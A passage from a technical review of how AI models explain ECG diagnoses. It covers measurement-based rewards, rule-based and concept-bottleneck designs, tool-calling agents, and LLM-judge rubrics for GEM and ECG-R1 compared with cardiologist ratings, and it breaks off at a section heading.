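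None of these methods rewards a cited number for matching the recording, and no one appears to have published such a reward for ECGs by October 2026. It would not be hard to write. If an answer cites $n$ values $v_i$, and software measures $f_i(x)$ for the same features on the recording $x$, one version is

$$R_{\text{measure}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|v_i-f_i(x)|}{t_i}\right),$$

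where $t_i$ is the error at which credit runs out. With $t_i=20$ ms and a measured PR interval of 214 ms, citing 220 ms would earn 0.7, citing 218 ms would earn 0.8, and citing 420 ms would earn nothing. Unlike the phrase reward, it gives a near miss more credit than a wild guess.

With such a reward, a model could raise its average score by citing only the heart rate, which is easy to measure, and leaving out the PR interval. *GLoC-EHR* tried its evidence test as a reward, but this favoured shorter lists of evidence, so it used the test as a loss instead. An ECG reward would probably have to specify which measurements each diagnosis requires. The reward would also pass on the measurement software's bias. If the software underestimates PR intervals, as Fan and colleagues found with FeatureDB on single leads, the model would learn to report normal intervals in patients with first-degree block.

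Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ECG-R1 still estimates QT intervals poorly, and propose adding a loss that penalises numerical error directly. For that to work, the encoder's vectors must contain information about the interval. If they don't, the developers would have to train the encoder too, as Li and colleagues did when they taught their model to locate abnormal beats.

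## Computing the diagnosis from the measurements

Better training texts and rewards encourage a model to use the PR interval, but the model can still diagnose from anything else in the recording. Developers can prevent this by building a system that calculates the diagnosis only from measured features. ECG machines have worked this way for decades, using hand-written rules. Newer designs replace the rules with a trained network or a language model, which can again let the diagnosis depend on some of the information that the rules excluded.

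### Rule-based programs

The commercial programs Uni-G and 12SL both derive diagnostic statements from their ECG measurements. They run on millions of ECG devices, according to *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*. Uni-G's developers at the University of Glasgow published its method in 1990. On the PTB-XL archive of about 21,800 recordings, 12SL issued 117 different statements.

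GE Healthcare publishes 12SL's decision rules in a manual for physicians, so a reader can look up the rule behind a statement and compare it with the measurements. But the measuring code is closed, so a reader can't see how the program arrived at a QRS duration of 124 ms.

An explanation taken from such a program is faithful by construction. If the measured PR interval falls from 220 ms to 160 ms, the program no longer reports "first-degree AV block". The explanation is also sufficient by the program's own criteria, because otherwise the rule would not have fired. The accuracy of the evidence depends on the delineation.

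### One case and a 10 ms error

In left bundle branch block, the signal reaches the left ventricle late, which widens the QRS complex and changes its shape. A simplified rule for the complete form has three conditions:

- the QRS complex lasts at least 120 ms
- the R wave is broad and notched in leads I, V5 and V6
- there is no Q wave in those leads

If the shape is right but the complex lasts only 110 to 119 ms, the rule reports an incomplete block.

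In an invented example, a patient's QRS complex starts at 1,560 ms, ends at 1,684 ms and has the shape typical of left bundle branch block. The program measures a duration of 124 ms, finds the notches and prints "complete left bundle branch block: QRS 124 ms, notched R waves in I, V5 and V6, no Q waves". The table shows what happens if the program marks the end of the complex too early.

| Marked end of QRS | Measured duration | Output |
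|---|---|---|
| 1,684 ms (correct) | 124 ms | Complete left bundle branch block |
| 1,674 ms | 114 ms | Incomplete left bundle branch block |
| 1,664 ms | 104 ms | No bundle branch block |

A 10 ms error in QRS duration can change the diagnosis, and the international standard for electrocardiographs allows errors with a standard deviation of 10 ms. The wrong diagnosis is still reported with the measurement that produced it, so a clinician knows what to remeasure. But 10 ms is a quarter of a millimetre on standard ECG paper, so the error is hard to see without the digital signal.

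Requiring several findings reduces false alarms. If a program measures a normal 96 ms QRS complex as 132 ms, the measurement meets the duration condition, but the program doesn't make the diagnosis without the notches. There is less protection against a false diagnosis of first-degree AV block, because a patient with normal rhythm already meets every condition except the long PR interval. Requiring more findings also means missing more true cases. If a program detects each of the three findings in 95% of true cases, and its errors are independent, it detects all three in 86%.

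### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model learns from data what a rule-based program has written into it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, defines the design as

$$\hat{y}=f(g(x)),\qquad g(x)\in\mathbb{R}^K.$$

For an ECG $x$, the network $g$ would predict a score for each of $K$ named concepts, such as "prolonged PR interval" or "notched R wave in V6". The function $f$, often a simple weighted sum, calculates the diagnosis $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone. A clinician who disagrees with a score can correct it, and $f$ then recalculates the diagnosis.

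Developers need labels for every concept as well as for the diagnosis, which is the main practical obstacle. ECG researchers can get many of the concept labels from measuring software. *ECGXtract* (2025) trains a network to predict the features in PTB-XL+, and this network can serve as the first half of a concept bottleneck. A network trained on the software's measurements also learns the software's errors.

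De Souza, Fernandes and colleagues built a nearly complete bottleneck in *Clinically Interpretable Zero-Shot ECG Classification via Multimodal Learning and Expert-Aligned Descriptors* (2025). They trained two encoders to give an ECG and its written description similar vectors. For a new ECG, the system compares the ECG's vector with the vectors of written criteria and reports a diagnosis if the similarity passes a threshold. The criterion for right bundle branch block is "QRS complex duration >120 ms with characteristic RBBB morphology".

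They compared the system with a similar network trained directly on diagnostic labels, testing both on 827 recordings. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Written criteria | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block | 0.670 | 0.696 |
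| Right bundle branch block | 0.843 | 0.982 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow rhythm) | 0.861 | 0.896 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.862 | 0.708 |
| Sinus tachycardia (fast rhythm) | 0.944 | 0.954 |
| Average | 0.861 | 0.871 |

De Souza and colleagues conclude that transparency need not reduce performance. The averages are close mainly because the label-trained network did unusually badly on atrial fibrillation. Without that condition, the label-trained network averages 0.904 and the transparent model 0.861.

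A more basic problem is that the system never measures the QRS complex. It matches the recording to a sentence that contains both "120 ms" and the diagnosis, "RBBB", so the match may depend on the diagnosis rather than the duration. The training descriptions, generated by Uni-G, may have encouraged this. The published example calls the PR interval "normal" and the QRS duration "prolonged" without giving either in milliseconds, and it attributes the ST changes to "RBBB". Changing "120" to "200" in the sentence being matched would show whether the number affects the match.

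*Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) also compares recordings with written observations, including some that count against each diagnosis. Experts validated the list of observations. Including evidence against a diagnosis brings the comparison closer to how clinicians weigh alternatives, but the method still relies on a recording's similarity to sentences instead of measurements of the waveform.

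### How information leaks through a concept score

Even a bottleneck with properly named concepts can pass on more information than the names suggest. Suppose developers train $g$ and $f$ together, and age helps to predict the diagnosis. The network could learn to score "prolonged PR interval" at 0.91 in older patients and 0.97 in younger ones. A clinician would read both scores as "prolonged", but $f$ could use the difference to adjust the diagnosis for age. Researchers call this leakage. The explanation would list every input to the diagnosis without showing that age affected it.

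Rounding each score to 0 or 1 prevents this form of leakage, but it also discards useful information. PR intervals of 205 ms and 320 ms both become 1, and five rounded scores can distinguish at most $2^5=32$ kinds of patient. Taking the values from fixed measuring software also prevents the leakage, because the software isn't trained on the diagnosis and so can't learn to encode age in the PR interval.

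Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, control which part of the model each diagnosis can use. Their network summarises a recording in 32 numbers. For most diagnoses, it then uses only a designated group:

- 16 "perfusion" numbers for heart attacks and ST-T changes
- eight "structure" numbers for hypertrophy
- eight "conduction" numbers for conduction faults

The model's diagnosis of a conduction fault depends only on the eight conduction numbers. None of these is a PR interval or a QRS duration, and the wiring doesn't guarantee what they represent. The model calculates all 32 numbers from one shared summary, which the developers intended to include context such as age and chronic illness, so age can affect the conduction numbers too.

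Jia and colleagues also trained versions that assigned diagnoses to the groups arbitrarily. The AUC stayed within 0.34 percentage points of the original, and the average F1 score did not differ significantly. They conclude that the clinical grouping makes decisions auditable without lowering F1. But if arbitrary groupings work about as well, the model's accuracy isn't evidence that its "conduction" numbers describe conduction.

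*CADENCE* (2026) looks for concepts such as the PR interval and QRS duration inside networks that other developers have trained. This can show that a network holds information about the PR interval, but the network doesn't have to use that information to make its diagnosis.

### Language models that receive measurements as text

*Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis with Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yu, Guo and Sano, 2023) uses a language model to apply the criteria. The system writes information extracted from the ECG as text and retrieves relevant medical knowledge. The language model then makes a diagnosis without training on labelled ECGs. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026), a survey, lists F1 scores of 0.669 for arrhythmias and 0.801 for sleep apnoea. The models were LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, so current ones might do better.

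With this design, the model's only information about the recording is the text, so it can't assess the P wave if the text contains no P-wave measurements. Even with the measurements, it can apply the wrong threshold or miss a PR interval of 220 ms in a long list. In *ALFRED*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that retrieval alone may not make the results reliable, and add knowledge curated by experts.

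A model can also answer from the wording of the question. *De-biased Multimodal Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found this risk in the ECG-QA question set. Of the recordings paired with the question "Is there anything unusual in this ECG?", 81.4% were normal, compared with only 13.3% of those paired with a question about ischaemia in the anterior leads. A model that had learned this pattern could score well whatever measurements it received.

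The same paper objects to converting ECGs into text at all, because the text keeps so little of the recording and because an outside classifier does most of the reasoning. The second objection applies to systems that give the language model tags such as "left bundle branch block", but not to those that give it a list of intervals, since the model then has to work out the diagnosis itself.

### Language models that call a measuring tool

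A tool-calling agent is a language model that can run other programs and use their output in its reply. In *ECG-Agent*, Chung, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained agents of four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, to hold conversations about an ECG. When a user asks about an interval, the agent runs the open-source program NeuroKit2 and puts the result into a sentence. If the tool returns no value, the agent can reply that it has no answer.

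Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the replies from 1 to 5 against reference answers it had written from Uni-G's measurements and cardiologists' diagnoses. On 12-lead recordings, the agents averaged 3.44 to 3.54 for accuracy, compared with 2.48 for GEM and 2.27 for PULSE. The smallest agent scored almost as well as the largest, presumably because the agents relied mainly on their tools. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they had trained on the same kind of dialogue. The scores also combine questions about diagnoses and measurements, so they don't show how accurate the intervals were. NeuroKit2 scored lowest for both the start and end of the QRS complex when Oh and colleagues compared programs on LUDB.

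In Gemini's scoring, 85% to 89% of the agents' replies about 12-lead recordings agreed with the tool's output, as did 91% to 94% of those about single leads. Chung and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it only compares the reply with the tool's output, so an agent could repeat the tool's PR interval exactly and still base its diagnosis on something else.

ECG-Agent's diagnoses come from a separate neural network that reads the waveform, rather than from its measurements. A user could ask about AV block and get the network's answer, then ask for the PR interval and get NeuroKit2's measurement, and no step checks that the two agree. The agent can therefore report a normal PR interval of 180 ms alongside a diagnosis of first-degree AV block.

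A tool must also return measurements relevant to the diagnosis. The ECG tool in *CardAIc-Agents* (2025), a broader heart-care system, extracts parameters "such as mean amplitude and standard deviation", neither of which appears in the criteria for AV block or bundle branch block.

Ordinary code can stop a language model from departing from its input. In *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues use a small language model to rewrite a fixed list of diagnoses as prose. A checking program then rejects any text that adds a diagnosis or contains a measurement. If one attempt to repair the text fails, the system prints the original list.

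This prevents invented numbers, but it also bans correct ones, and the list comes from a neural network rather than measurements. The same kind of check could support grounded explanations if it allowed "QRS 124 ms" whenever that value was in the measurement table. Fixed rules would make the diagnosis, the language model would only put it into words, and the checker would compare every number and diagnosis in the text with the rules' output.

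### Conditions with no agreed criterion

Measurement-based designs work best for diagnoses that cardiologists already define by measurements. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists several targets that doctors don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG, including high blood pressure in the lungs, high blood potassium and reduced ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors normally measure it with ultrasound, and no accepted ECG interval identifies a low value.

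Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, tested how much measurements could reveal. They paired 40,994 ECGs from Stanford with ultrasound scans, and counted an ejection fraction below 35% as low. One of their simpler models was a formula with five measurements, all of which a clinician can take by hand:

$$z=-9.10+0.00369\,T+0.0203\,Q+0.0197\,H-0.000476\,D+0.00673\,C.$$

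$T$ is the T-wave height in lead aVR and $D$ is the deepest point of the QRS complex in V3, both in microvolts. $Q$ is the QRS duration in V3 in ms, $H$ is the heart rate in beats per minute and $C$ is the QTc in ms. The estimated probability of a low ejection fraction is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

The table applies the formula to two invented patients.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| T-wave height in aVR | −200 µV | +50 µV |
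| QRS duration in V3 | 95 ms | 140 ms |
| Heart rate | 70 | 90 |
| Deepest point of QRS in V3 | −1,000 µV | −2,000 µV |
| QTc | 420 ms | 480 ms |
| Estimated probability | 3.8% | 47% |

If the software measured patient A's QRS complex 20 ms too long, the estimate would rise only from 3.8% to 5.6%. Small measurement errors change a weighted score only slightly, but an error of a few milliseconds can reverse the result of a threshold rule.

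The five numbers are faithful evidence because the formula uses nothing else. They aren't sufficient evidence, because no accepted criterion turns them into a diagnosis, whereas a PR interval of 220 ms is enough by itself to count as long. An accurate explanation would include a probability and the measurements that raised it.

### The accuracy gap

Hughes and colleagues compared their measurement models with a neural network that read the waveform directly. The table gives AUCs for low ejection fraction at Stanford and two other sites.

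| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on the waveform | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Decision trees on 555 measurements | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Decision trees on 5 measurements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Weighted sum of 5 measurements | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| T-wave height in aVR alone | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

At Stanford, restricting the model to 555 measurements lowered performance by 0.02, which was not a statistically significant difference. The simple formula lowered it by 0.08, so most of the formula's loss came from keeping the model small enough to understand. The 555-measurement model has 50 decision trees with 6,350 cut-offs in total, so no clinician could follow how it combines its inputs, even though each one is a measurement.

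A developer could summarise such a model with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* does this for a similar task. The values would show how much the QRS duration contributed to the prediction, but not whether it met a diagnostic criterion.

The network kept its advantage at Columbia but not in the UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy volunteers. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the UK Biobank's ECG machines process the signal differently, but they couldn't find the difference. Measuring software may remove such differences before they reach the model. The UK Biobank estimates are imprecise, though, because only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction.

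The gap also depends on the condition. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks did much better than measurements at identifying patients with atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded during normal rhythm. They say networks have offered only slight gains over criteria applied by people for simpler diagnoses.

Results on PTB-XL also vary by task. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020) found that neural networks outperformed feature-based algorithms "by a large margin". *PTB-XL+* later trained decision trees on better measurements and reached average AUCs of 0.889 with Uni-G's features, 0.879 with ECGDeli's and 0.871 with 12SL's. The network still scored higher on the full set of diagnoses, but the trees using ECGDeli's features scored higher on rhythm. One likely reason is that ECGDeli measures each beat separately and reports how much the values vary, which a median beat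 can't show.

End-to-end models aren't reliably better even at diagnoses that follow from a single interval. *ECG-LLM* (2026) lists exact interval reasoning among the limitations of its model, a language model that reads the raw signal. Its supplement, *ECG-LLM Foundation Model for ECG-Based Cardiac Reasoning*, reports that on yes-or-no questions about PTB-XL recordings, the model was right 82% of the time about a prolonged PR interval and 67% about first-degree AV block. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the figures were 68% and 83%, respectively. Each figure comes from only about 60 questions, but a rule-based program would answer both kinds of question by measuring the PR interval.

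For ejection fraction, the supplement reports 95% accuracy on 1,000 UK Biobank recordings, but only 32% when accuracy is averaged across categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The model mostly recognised the common category and missed the unusual results that a doctor would look for.

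## Scoring explanations against a reference text

Most of the explanation scores quoted so far, such as GEM's 75 for feature grounding, come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. The judge compares an explanation with a reference text and scores it against a rubric. It can grade thousands of explanations, but its input doesn't include the ECG.

### The Grounded ECG Understanding task

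Lan and colleagues introduced the rubric with GEM, in a benchmark called Grounded ECG Understanding. The test set has 2,381 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG that GEM was not trained on. For NeurIPS 2025, they added 2,041 recordings from PTB-XL. The tested model writes an interpretation of each recording. GPT-4o, the judge, then receives the interpretation and the reference in one prompt and returns scores with a brief reason for each.

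The prompt describes the reference as a clinician's interpretation and does not make clear which text this is. Lan and colleagues use "ground-truth report" in their case studies to mean the hospital's own short report. But Jin and colleagues, who reused the recordings, call them the ECG-Grounding test set, and ECG-Grounding consists of texts that GPT-4o wrote from reports and measurements. One of their judge's comments also says that the reference gives "specific diagnoses supported by ECG findings", which fits a GPT-4o text better than a report reading "Atrial fibrillation."

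Five of the eight dimensions award points for each item that the judge identifies.

| Dimension | Points |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | Per diagnosis: 2 if correct and supported by ECG features, 1 if mostly correct but missing key support, 0 if wrong or vague |
| Analysis completeness | 1 for each key feature addressed correctly, 0 if omitted or inaccurate |
| Analysis relevance | Per point: 2 if it strongly supports the diagnosis, 1 if relevant but not fully justified, 0 if unrelated or misleading |
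| Lead assessment coverage | 1 for each lead adequately assessed, 0 if omitted or inaccurate |
| Lead assessment accuracy | Per lead: 2 if close to expected values, 1 if slightly inconsistent, 0 if it contradicts ECG norms |

The other three give the whole explanation a score from 0 to 100.

| Score | ECG feature grounding | Evidence-based reasoning | Clinical diagnostic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
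| 100 | Cites all relevant features and links them to the diagnoses | Reaches the diagnosis logically, with thorough justification of every necessary step | Follows a structured clinical approach and considers all relevant factors |
| 80 | Cites features explicitly and links them to the diagnoses | Reaches the diagnosis logically, with clear justification | Follows a structured clinical approach |
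| 50 | Cites some features, but incompletely | Gives some reasoning, but not every step | Shows some clinical reasoning, but incompletely |
| 0 | Cites no specific waveform features | Reasoning is unclear or does not come from the findings | Lacks structured clinical reasoning |

No level in the second table requires a cited value to be true. An explanation's feature grounding score rises from 80 to 100 if it cites more features. The prompt defines lead assessment accuracy as agreement with "standard ECG interpretation", not with the patient's measurements. An explanation could therefore earn full points for citing a typical value that is false for the patient, or lose points for citing an unusual value that is true.

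### What GEM's gains compare

The March 2025 preprint by Lan and colleagues gives these scores, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Dimension | PULSE | GEM built on LLaVA | GEM built on PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy (%) | 75.94 | 86.34 | 86.21 |
| Analysis completeness | 2.37 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Analysis relevance | 2.39 | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| Lead assessment coverage | 5.84 | 51.60 | 51.60 |
| Lead assessment accuracy | 2.00 | 33.27 | 33.07 |
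| ECG feature grounding | 50.18 | 74.48 | 74.95 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | 52.40 | 75.09 | 74.70 |
| Clinical diagnostic fidelity | 51.63 | 75.28 | 74.87 |

Lan and colleagues describe lead coverage as the average number of leads analysed, but GEM's score of 51.60 is impossible for a 12-lead ECG. If the scores are percentages, GEM covered about six leads per recording and PULSE fewer than one.

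The preprint's abstract claims gains of 7.4% in prediction, 22.7% in explainability and 24.8% in grounding. These match differences in points between PULSE and the better version of GEM:

- **Prediction:** 92.6 against 85.2 for accuracy on CSN, a test of naming abnormalities
- **Explainability:** 75.09 against 52.40 for evidence-based reasoning
- **Grounding:** 74.95 against 50.18 for feature grounding

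The first two gains belong to the version built on LLaVA. The third belongs to the version built on PULSE, which improved on PULSE by only one point on CSN. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Lan and colleagues give the grounding gain as 25.3% and leave the other two unchanged.

If GPT-4o had awarded only the rubric's scores of 50 and 80 for feature grounding, GEM's average of 75 would mean that about five in six of its answers received an 80, while nearly all of PULSE's received a 50. GEM would therefore be citing features much more often than PULSE. GPT-4o also wrote the grounded texts used to train GEM, so it may score GEM higher for its style.

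In another test in the preprint, GPT-4o scored reports on PTB-XL recordings for how accurately they identified rhythms, described waveforms and gave diagnoses. The best version of GEM scored 67.1 out of 100, and PULSE scored 61.3. GEM's lead is much smaller here than on the three explanation scores, but the tests also used different recordings.

### General and medical models on the same test

Jin and colleagues used the 2,381 recordings to compare ECG-R1 with two proprietary models, five open general-purpose models, six medical models, PULSE and GEM. They chose DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the judge instead of GPT-4o because GPT-4o is closed and might become unavailable. They later had GLM-5, an open model, grade the answers again.

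They also replaced the two lead dimensions with one, lead evidence validity. It awards up to 2 points for each lead or group of leads that matters to the diagnosis, if the explanation cites matching evidence. An explanation therefore gains little by discussing all 12 leads when only three are relevant.

The table gives DeepSeek's score first and GLM-5's second.

| Model | Diagnosis accuracy (%) | Analysis completeness | Lead evidence validity | Feature grounding |
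|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (proprietary) | 13.40 / 14.47 | 2.41 / 1.85 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 30.13 / 38.84 |
| GPT-5.1-Instant (proprietary) | 31.48 / 31.75 | 3.03 / 2.17 | 1.92 / 1.64 | 47.29 / 54.54 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 (open) | 25.29 / 29.24 | 2.83 / 1.90 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 38.82 / 43.23 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 29.27 / 33.81 | 1.83 / 2.82 | 0.18 / 0.31 | 33.21 / 44.85 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 25.23 / 29.23 | 3.20 / 1.92 | 0.81 / 1.02 | 42.04 / 48.07 |
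| PULSE | 66.13 / 70.66 | 1.90 / 1.93 | 0.19 / 0.67 | 41.60 / 49.44 |
| GEM | 74.70 / 78.99 | 4.25 / 4.05 | 4.41 / 4.87 | 65.34 / 74.23 |
| ECG-R1 | 80.29 / 83.29 | 6.51 / 4.18 | 5.81 / 4.66 | 80.57 / 86.96 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the public should not trust unchecked ECG readings from general or medical models. The low diagnosis scores support this for the versions they tested, although newer versions of both proprietary models now exist. The size of the gap between models is harder to interpret because PULSE, GEM and ECG-R1 had all trained on reports from the hospital that supplied the test recordings, which gave them an advantage in matching its wording and choice of diagnoses.

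Feature grounding scores depend little on whether the diagnosis is correct. PULSE's diagnoses were correct about twice as often as GPT-5.1-Instant's, yet both judges scored GPT-5.1-Instant higher on feature grounding. It mentioned more features, and the rubric gives credit for that even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### How far the judges agree

GEM's scores vary considerably with the judge, but its lead over PULSE is fairly stable. This table combines GPT-4o's scores for the version of GEM built on PULSE with the scores Jin and colleagues obtained from their two judges.

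| Judge | Feature grounding, PULSE | Feature grounding, GEM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 75.0 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 41.6 | 65.3 | 23.7 |
| GLM-5 | 49.4 | 74.2 | 24.8 |

The difference in evidence-based reasoning is also stable, at 22 to 24 points. GEM's lead is about the same size when two unrelated models do the scoring, so any bias GPT-4o has toward its own style can't explain most of it.

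ECG-R1's lead over GEM depends more on the judge. Its average advantage on the three 100-point dimensions falls from 17.5 points with DeepSeek to 14.1 with GLM-5. With GLM-5, ECG-R1 also has almost no advantage in completeness, and GEM scores higher on lead evidence validity. DeepSeek may have given higher scores to explanations in the style of the training texts it wrote, or the two judges may divide an explanation into features differently.

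Jin and colleagues compared how DeepSeek and GPT-4o score diagnosis accuracy. The reported percentage is the share of listed items that score above 0, so an item with 1 point counts as much as one with 2. In one case, GPT-4o divided an answer into two items and scored them 2 and 1, which gives 100%. DeepSeek split the same answer into four items. It accepted sinus rhythm with first-degree AV block but rejected an old heart attack, lateral ischaemia and coronary artery disease, which gives 25%.

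Jin and colleagues argue that DeepSeek is the better judge because it checks each claim and penalizes missed or invented diagnoses more heavily. In this case, DeepSeek's list shows errors that GPT-4o's grouping obscures. But they present only three cases, don't report how often the judges agree, and include no cardiologist's score for the same answers. A stricter judge could be more accurate, or it could reject findings that the ECG shows.

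The score also depends on which items the judge lists. If the judge lists only the claims an answer makes, an omitted diagnosis doesn't lower the percentage.

### One false number

Suppose that a patient has first-degree AV block with a true PR interval of 220 ms, and a model writes this invented explanation:

*Sinus rhythm at 64 beats per minute. In lead II, the PR interval is 220 ms, above the 200 ms limit, and a QRS complex follows every P wave. The QRS complex is narrow. These findings indicate first-degree AV block.*

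Changing only the PR interval in the explanation from 220 ms to 260 ms makes it false, but the new value still fits the diagnosis. The table shows one reasonable way to apply Lan and colleagues' rubric when the reference names the diagnoses without a PR interval, and when it gives the interval as 220 ms.

| Dimension | 220 ms | 260 ms, no PR interval in reference | 260 ms, reference gives 220 ms |
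|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Analysis completeness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Analysis relevance | 4 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Lead assessment coverage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead assessment accuracy | 2 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| ECG feature grounding | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Clinical diagnostic fidelity | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the reference omits the PR interval, the judge can't detect the change on any dimension, because nothing in either text contradicts 260 ms. If the reference gives 220 ms, the judge can detect the mismatch and has reason to deduct points on four dimensions. Diagnosis accuracy can still stay at 100%, because the judge might lower the AV block score from 2 to 1 for weak support, but any score above 0 counts as correct.

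If the judge follows the rubric literally, the scores on the three 100-point dimensions stay the same in both cases, because the explanation still cites a feature, links it to the diagnosis and presents its reasoning in order. A judge that detected the mismatch might lower these scores anyway, but the rubric doesn't require it.

A change to 180 ms would be easier to detect, because a judge that applies the 200 ms limit could reject this value as support for the diagnosis, whatever the reference contains. The rubric can therefore test whether the evidence is sufficient much better than whether it is accurate. It doesn't test faithfulness, because the judge has no access to the model that wrote the explanation.

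In the case that the two judges scored 100% and 25%, DeepSeek gave full points for first-degree AV block and cited "PR interval of 280 ms" as part of the specific ECG support. If the reference contained a PR interval, DeepSeek could have compared the two values, but it could not have measured the interval itself.

### When the reference is wrong

Like ECG-R1's phrase reward, the rubric can penalise a model that gives the true value when the reference gives a false one.

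In one of Lan and colleagues' published cases, GEM gives a patient's heart rate as 121 beats per minute and GPT-4o's target text gives 132. Both texts diagnose atrial fibrillation with a rapid ventricular response, which either rate would support. The hospital's report contains no heart rate, so a judge couldn't use it to check either number. A judge with the target text could see that the numbers differ but would have to assume that 132 is right.

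The same problem affects whole findings. In the atrial fibrillation case, GPT-4o's text ruled out ischaemia, but a cardiologist suspected it. A model that reported ischaemia could lose points even though it agreed with the cardiologist.

*ECG-LLM* uses a newer judge prompt that avoids some of this by grading answers against diagnostic statements. It scores correctness, completeness and specificity separately, and lowers the specificity score for unsupported extra findings. For PTB-XL, the judge must treat the original report as the main reference and the English version as a translation aid, so a mistranslation is less likely to become part of the answer key. But the prompt is for grading diagnoses, so the false PR interval of 260 ms would probably pass here too.

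### Why developers use a judge anyway

The obvious reason to use a language model as the judge is the time cardiologists would need. Jin and colleagues' main table has 17 rows, counting two versions of ECG-R1, so it covers more than 40,000 explanations. A cardiologist who spent five minutes on each would need about 3,400 hours to read them once. A second model can rescore the whole set, as GLM-5 did.

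A judge can also grade a whole report, including statements that are hard to turn into measurement rules. It can treat "QTc within normal limits" and "normal QTc" as equivalent, which the phrase-matching reward in ECG-R1's training could not do. It can assess whether a mention of a narrow QRS complex is relevant to the diagnosis or is true but only filler. A benchmark that uses the ECG signal can check the QTc interval itself, but it needs a rule for every finding it scores.

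Developers can also compare the judge's scores with expert ratings to get some idea of when to trust the judge. Lan and colleagues asked eight board-certified cardiologists to rate 200 training texts by GPT-4o, 200 by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 interpretations by GEM on seven scales from 1 to 5. They concluded that GPT-4o's texts were clinically reliable and DeepSeek-R1's even better. This supports using such texts as references, although a good average rating doesn't show how often a cited interval is wrong. Lan and colleagues list judge bias among their method's limitations and propose several independent judges and more expert ratings.

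### What cardiologists preferred

Jin and colleagues had four cardiologists independently rate 100 randomly chosen test cases on the same seven scales. Their description of the study mentions only GEM and ECG-R1, but the results also include PULSE and GPT-5.1-Instant. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Criterion | GPT-5.1-Instant | PULSE | GEM | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the analysis | 2.80 | 3.59 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
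| Freedom from medical errors | 2.83 | 3.97 | 3.89 | 4.34 |
| Completeness | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.05 | 4.43 |
| Reasoning quality | 2.80 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.48 |
| New findings | 2.46 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.25 |
| Clinical value | 2.66 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 4.38 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.66 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 4.38 |

The cardiologists and both LLM judges rank ECG-R1 first on every criterion. They also agree that GEM reasons better and more completely than PULSE.

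But the cardiologists rated PULSE slightly above GEM for freedom from errors, new findings, clinical value and overall satisfaction. The margins are at most 0.12 points, so the two models are effectively level, whereas the LLM judges had put GEM more than 20 points ahead on all three explanation dimensions. Jin and colleagues suggest that PULSE made fewer factual errors because its answers were shorter. If so, GEM's additional evidence made its explanations more complete but no more useful to a cardiologist, perhaps because some of that evidence was wrong.

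The cardiologists also disagreed with the judges about GPT-5.1-Instant, rating it well below PULSE for completeness, while both judges scored it above. The rating scale measures whether an explanation discusses the relevant features accurately, and the cardiologists may have been better at noticing when one didn't.

The table reports a standard deviation of 0.10 for PULSE's ratings on freedom from errors. Whole-number ratings that average 3.97 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.17, so the figure probably describes averages rather than individual ratings. The table includes no measure of agreement among the four cardiologists.

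These ratings also do not measure how many of the cited intervals were accurate. The error scale covers medical factual errors in the text, which a cardiologist can often judge from medical knowledge alone. For example, a PR interval of 260 ms is plausible in a patient with first-degree AV block, so someone would have to measure it on the trace to know whether it is correct.

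## Scoring explanations against the waveform

In March 2026, two groups published ways to automate that measurement. Oh and colleagues ask a model questions about each finding behind a diagnosis and compare its answers with measurements from the recording. In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) let the model write its explanation freely, then turn each claim into code and run it on the signal.

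### Four steps for each finding

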